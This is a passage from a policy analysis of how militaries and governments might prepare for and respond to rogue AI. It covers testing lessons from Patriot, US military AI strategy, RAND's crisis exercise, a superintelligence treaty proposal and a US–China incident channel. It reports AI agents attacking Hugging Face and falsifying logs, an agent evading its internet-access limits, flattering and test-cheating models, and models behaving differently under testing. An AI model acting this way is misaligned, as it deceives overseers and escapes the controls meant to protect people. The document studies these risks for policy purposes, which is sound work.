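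The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents, although it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly. Batteries got little information from other radars and aircraft, so a crew could be "very much alone". Finally, the way Patriot operated didn't suit this war. It was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people can't react quickly enough, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

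Those numbers make even a very accurate system dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4 false alarms

With nine real missiles, nearly a third of the alarms would be false. The actual problem was harder, because there were about 60 Patriot units and several might see the same aircraft.

Patriot had been in service for years, and training exercises had already shown that the identification system was unreliable. The board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair. More testing would not have saved the three crew members unless somebody had acted on the results.

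The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. This would give a crew more chance to question a false alarm, but it would slow the response to a real attack. The designers of a hunter/killer AI would face the same choice between speed and human control, and their system would encounter far more harmless programs than hostile ones.

### Defences that nobody can test realistically

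A system meant to recognise a surprise nuclear attack can't be tested the way the Pentagon could test interceptors, by firing them at practice targets. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre of CNAS described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. It used signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the movements of political leaders. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports, so they supplied bad data. Nobody could check the estimates against real attacks because there were none.

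Soviet early warning also failed in 1983, when a computer reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would be so small and did not report the warning as an attack. Scharre asks whether an AI in his place would have shown the same judgement. It might have if its designers had thought of that case, but they can't foresee every false alarm.

Engineers can't fully test several of the weapons against AI before using them. They can test a hunter/killer AI on an isolated network, but they can't find out how a rogue AI more capable than any existing model would respond to it. Nobody will rehearse a worldwide internet shutdown or set off 50 nuclear bursts as a trial.

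### The American military's AI strategy

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race and states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system acts as its developers and users intend.

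The memorandum gives officials specific reasons to hurry. It sets a target of getting the latest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Leaders of seven "pace-setting projects" must report progress every month, including how quickly they deploy systems, and give a first demonstration within six months. One project is to develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including carrying out an attack.

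Test and evaluation is listed as a "blocker", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were already at war.

The Pentagon is still legally required to test its systems, and the strategy calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback from users within days. That may be a good way to find faults in a program that summarises reports, but it is a poor way to find a rare fault in a weapon, as Patriot's crews discovered. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time for longer studies. DARPA planned its SABER programme, which tests attacks on battlefield AI, to last 24 months. The armed forces could replace a model many times before a study of that length was finished.

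According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a US Navy strategy repeats the Pentagon's judgement that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. Many use it for office work, but others use it for military planning and combat operations. These figures don't show whether anyone has skipped important tests.

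### What China says

In public, China mostly calls for restraint. In a position paper on military AI in December 2021, the Chinese government urged countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. In July 2025 it published a plan for international cooperation on AI, within days of an American plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

Chinese military planners also fear falling behind, a concern close to the American argument for speed. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a growing gap between the country's forces and the most advanced ones.

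The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, thinks China wants to slow everyone else down while it catches up, though Beijing has not endorsed this account of its motives. A country that is behind might want restraint both because a race is dangerous and because it is losing. Whatever China's motives, American officials who believe the institute will treat Chinese appeals for caution as another reason to hurry.

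### Developers' promises to pause

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in one of the 2025 essays in the Perry World House collection that competition had already reduced the time AI companies allowed for testing their models. Companies had sometimes held a new model back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that the companies had become better at testing, but argues that if this fully explained the shorter testing times, they would also have been fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding models were cheating on the problems people gave them.

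Brundage also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Anthropic went further in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

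The new rule follows the same logic as *D*/*e*, since only a developer that is ahead can take precautions without falling behind. But the model's prediction that a developer with no lead will take no precautions is too extreme, as Anthropic kept testing its models.

Later in 2026 the companies were more cautious than a simple race model would predict. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that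 the company had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI gave up a release, which is expensive, while its competitors were still launching models. This is good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always push a company into releasing a model. But OpenAI's pauses came after incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it resumed its largest run.

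The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other firms can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so much of the risk falls on its developer, as it does in *To regulate or not*. This gives a company more reason to fix faults that embarrass it than to guard against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone equally and has not happened yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together. Anthropic had already withdrawn a promise to stop alone. Both positions fit a developer in the middle row of the experiment's table, which would be careful alongside a careful rival but not alongside a reckless one.

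### Is it an arms race?

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. He argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two comparable rivals are in an arms race if competition makes their military spending grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 or 5 per cent.

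American military spending on AI was far too small to produce such growth. By one estimate, it was $5 billion in the 2020 budget year, out of total military spending of more than $700 billion. Doubling it would have raised the total by only about 0.7 per cent. Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when AI accounted for roughly 1 per cent of the military budget. He prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the winner is whoever learns to use the technology best.

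The argument is sound for military budgets, but those budgets leave out much of what armies now compete with. The January 2026 strategy, which uses the phrase "AI arms race", plans to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in American AI. Very little of that money buys weapons, as Scharre pointed out in 2021, yet the models it pays for can reach soldiers within a month.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different objection, that a race needs a finishing line. They say this is why nobody talks of a GDP race. AGI could be a finishing line if reaching it first let one country dominate the others, but in 2025 they did not think governments or companies were yet acting mainly to reach it first. The American military strategy is partly consistent with their view, because it focuses on using existing models quickly and does not mention AGI.

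Scharre warns that merely believing they are in a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing, so the choice of words matters. He also fears an arms race in speed, in which each side hands more decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster. High-frequency trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets, and exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly. No one could impose such a halt in a war between two automated armies. Scharre expects any shift to such automated warfare to take decades, although Ukraine has already moved quickly to adopt autonomy in its drones where jamming left it little choice.

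Armed forces can also rush a dangerous machine into service without pressure from a foreign rival. Four V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. The programme had planned 103 tests of a hazardous type of airflow but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. The same airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

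## Crisis plans and agreements between states

A government that waits until an attack to think about rogue AI will have to choose quickly among weapons it has barely tested. Governments can prepare by planning and rehearsing their own responses, and by agreeing on some matters with rival governments in advance.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND rehearsed such a crisis four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the American president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend what he should do.

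Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 included just one official. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what well-informed people would ask for in a crisis than of what a real cabinet would do.

The players first learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

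The players' recommendations depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

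Two of the groups also discussed what civilians should do, but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. They also wanted a way to attack the rogue AI, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, published his doubts about those weapons a month later.

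One group pointed out that the AI had probably got into the communications they would need to organise a response. The players also lacked a quick way to analyse a captured AI, backups for systems such as finance and health care, and a private channel to Beijing.

### Choosing a weapon without knowing the attacker

A response that works against one attacker can be disastrous if the attacker is someone else. In the example below, either China or a rogue AI has attacked the United States, and the losses are invented.

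| American response | Loss if China did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it | Best if the chance that China did it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Chinese systems | 20 | 100 | Above 75% |
| Isolate American systems and keep investigating | 40 | 40 | 50% to 75% |
| Share information and work with China | 60 | 20 | Below 50% |

The worst mistake in the table is attacking China over something a rogue AI did. The United States would be starting a war with the country whose help it most needed, and the AI would keep spreading. Even if the US government thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible, it should not attack.

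The middle row resembles the measures that the RAND players called "no-regret", which make sense whoever is to blame. These included protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But waiting is also risky, because a rogue AI that doubled every three days would have about five times as many copies after a week's investigation. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

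Identifying a rogue AI took time in a real case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI was investigating its own agents with its own records. A government investigating an unknown program on foreign servers would have much less evidence, and might never get the certainty that RAND gave its players in the second half.

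The country where the AI is running also has to work out who is responsible. Suppose American officials correctly identify a rogue AI on servers in Shanghai and attack those servers. If Chinese officials haven't yet noticed the AI, they will see only an American cyberattack on Chinese computers. Any weapon used across a border therefore depends on both governments identifying the same culprit at about the same time.

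### Preparing for a loss of control

An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), sets out what governments and developers should do before such an attack. It divides the work into detection, escalation and containment.

Detection is difficult because experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs would be. Governments rely mainly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and criteria, and to share more information, including about who has large amounts of compute.

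Escalation means deciding when an incident is serious enough to pass on, and to whom. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. For example, OpenAI's rule giving staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false determines when to pause an agent, but not when to call the government. Their report recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments protect whistleblowers and consider requiring companies to report incidents.

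Developers should prepare containment measures that they can use quickly and adapt. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Vermeer reached much the same conclusion about an AI that has already spread.

Governments have since made the most progress on reporting. Three days after the RAND report came out, a 2024 European Union law began requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone, though it separately covers a model that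 deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Fifteen days is a long time if an AI is copying itself, and reporting rules do not set out how to contain an AI that has already escaped.

### An agreement to stop short of superintelligence

States could also try to prevent the crisis by agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the halt to cover every country.

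The agreement would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit. Under that limit, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

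The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features on the chips might later do some of this checking.

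A rough calculation shows what someone could do with 16 unmonitored chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

A secret run of the banned size would therefore be impractically slow on the largest permitted cluster. But a run of 10²² FLOP, which is supposed to need approval, would take only 18 days.

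Better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about an eightieth of that after four years, and the 16 chips could train it in about three weeks. The coalition would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars.

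The research ban would be much harder to verify, because people can develop ideas without a large building or power supply. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and spy on one another. Inspectors would also check whether permitted training runs used unfamiliar methods, which could be a sign of secret research. Some projects would probably still escape notice, since a few researchers can work on an algorithm in secret.

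The proposal also depends on political will that Scher and colleagues admit does not exist. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, and adding restrictions later.

### Force as the last resort

The coalition would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions first. If those failed, its members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. This wording could permit sabotage and perhaps bombing, so the agreement could bring back the danger it is meant to remove. A coalition that bombed a data centre to stop superintelligence would run many of the same risks as a state that did so under MAIM, including misjudging what the data centre was doing.

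Scher and colleagues answer this mainly by comparing the agreement with a race towards superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that racing is more dangerous than their plan. They also cite earlier cases of countries intervening to stop violations of arms control agreements. The drawbacks they list include the loss of useful AI, leaks of sensitive information and the risk of authoritarian abuse, but not war.

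The inspections themselves offer a better answer. Members would accept them in advance, rather than under threat of sabotage as in MAIM, so the coalition would usually have evidence before it considered force. The offender would also have agreed to the rules, or at least known them.

This would help most against a small country with one secret data centre. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would face a nuclear power that has a large AI industry and could seize thousands of monitored chips overnight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place might let a country build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the time needed to build it to a decade or more, but people would also lose AI services they already use. They chose the milder plan because they thought states were more likely to accept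 it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a much more modest agreement, reached by their presidents in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. At talks on AI risk in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computers, alarmed both governments.

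On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

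Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had given some idea of the purpose before the summit, saying the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48 (2026). On 10 November he added that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

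Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported.

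By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. They had promised to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, and it was unclear whether the Shenzhen summit counted as that round.

### What the channel could carry in a crisis

The specialists VOA interviewed mostly expect a notification system. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

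Chan's threshold would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it might be too high for a rogue AI to be reported in time. An AI that was quietly copying itself would do little visible harm in the days when the two countries had the best chance of stopping it.

If American officials suspected a rogue AI, the simplest message they could send Beijing would be that the United States had not attacked anyone. Beijing would have little reason to believe a denial alone, because a real attacker would say the same. It would be more convincing to send technical evidence, such as a digital fingerprint of the AI's files and the addresses of infected servers in China, which Chinese engineers could check for themselves. The Americans could then ask China to disconnect those servers, which would be much safer than attacking them.

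Governments could also use the channel to warn each other before they act. If the United States planned to shut down part of its own internet, a message an hour earlier might keep China from mistaking the outage for preparation for war. A warning of a nuclear burst would be far harder to believe, since China would have to trust the message while watching missiles launch.

Sharing evidence is risky because details of how the AI breaks into computers could help the other side's hackers. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A rogue AI might also read the messages or forge them. The two governments would need equipment separate from ordinary networks, and officials who already know each other. Triolo thinks they would probably also need dedicated technical staff, possibly in existing AI safety bodies.

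### What each side could check

States could limit the weapons they use against AI, the targets they attack or the AI they build. The table compares how much of each limit a rival could verify.

| Limit | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | Numbers and bases, using satellites and inspectors | What they are aimed at |
| Hunter/killer AI and other cyberweapons | Almost nothing | Copies on any disk |
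| No attacks on AI data centres | A bombing, once it has happened | Sabotage that looks like a fault |
| Human control of military AI | Very little | Whether the person made a real decision |
| Large training runs | Big sites, chip sales and, with inspectors, how the chips are used | Small clusters, smuggled chips and new algorithms |

Treaties have successfully limited missiles, but a limit designed to protect data centres would have to cover many ordinary weapons. The drones that hit Amazon's buildings could just as easily have hit an airbase, so no army would give them up to protect data centres.

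A promise not to attack certain targets lets both sides keep their weapons. India and Pakistan signed one in 1988 that covers each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every year since 1992. Neither can verify where the other's missiles are aimed, but both would know if one hit a listed site. The United States and China could make a similar promise about AI data centres and exchange lists of them. This would go further than the law of armed conflict, which protects a data centre only while it is civilian. The promise would be weakest against covert sabotage, and a government might leave its most secret project off the list.

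As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding limits how armies make decisions, and such a limit is even harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a machine's advice is technically involved, and an outsider could not distinguish this from careful review.

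Limits on large training runs are the easiest of these to verify, at least while training needs thousands of chips in a few buildings. They also require the biggest concessions, since each country would have to let inspectors into its leading AI projects and give up the chance of winning the race. But if inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running hospital software and not training a superintelligence, a rival would have less reason to attack it, and a promise about targets would be easier to keep.
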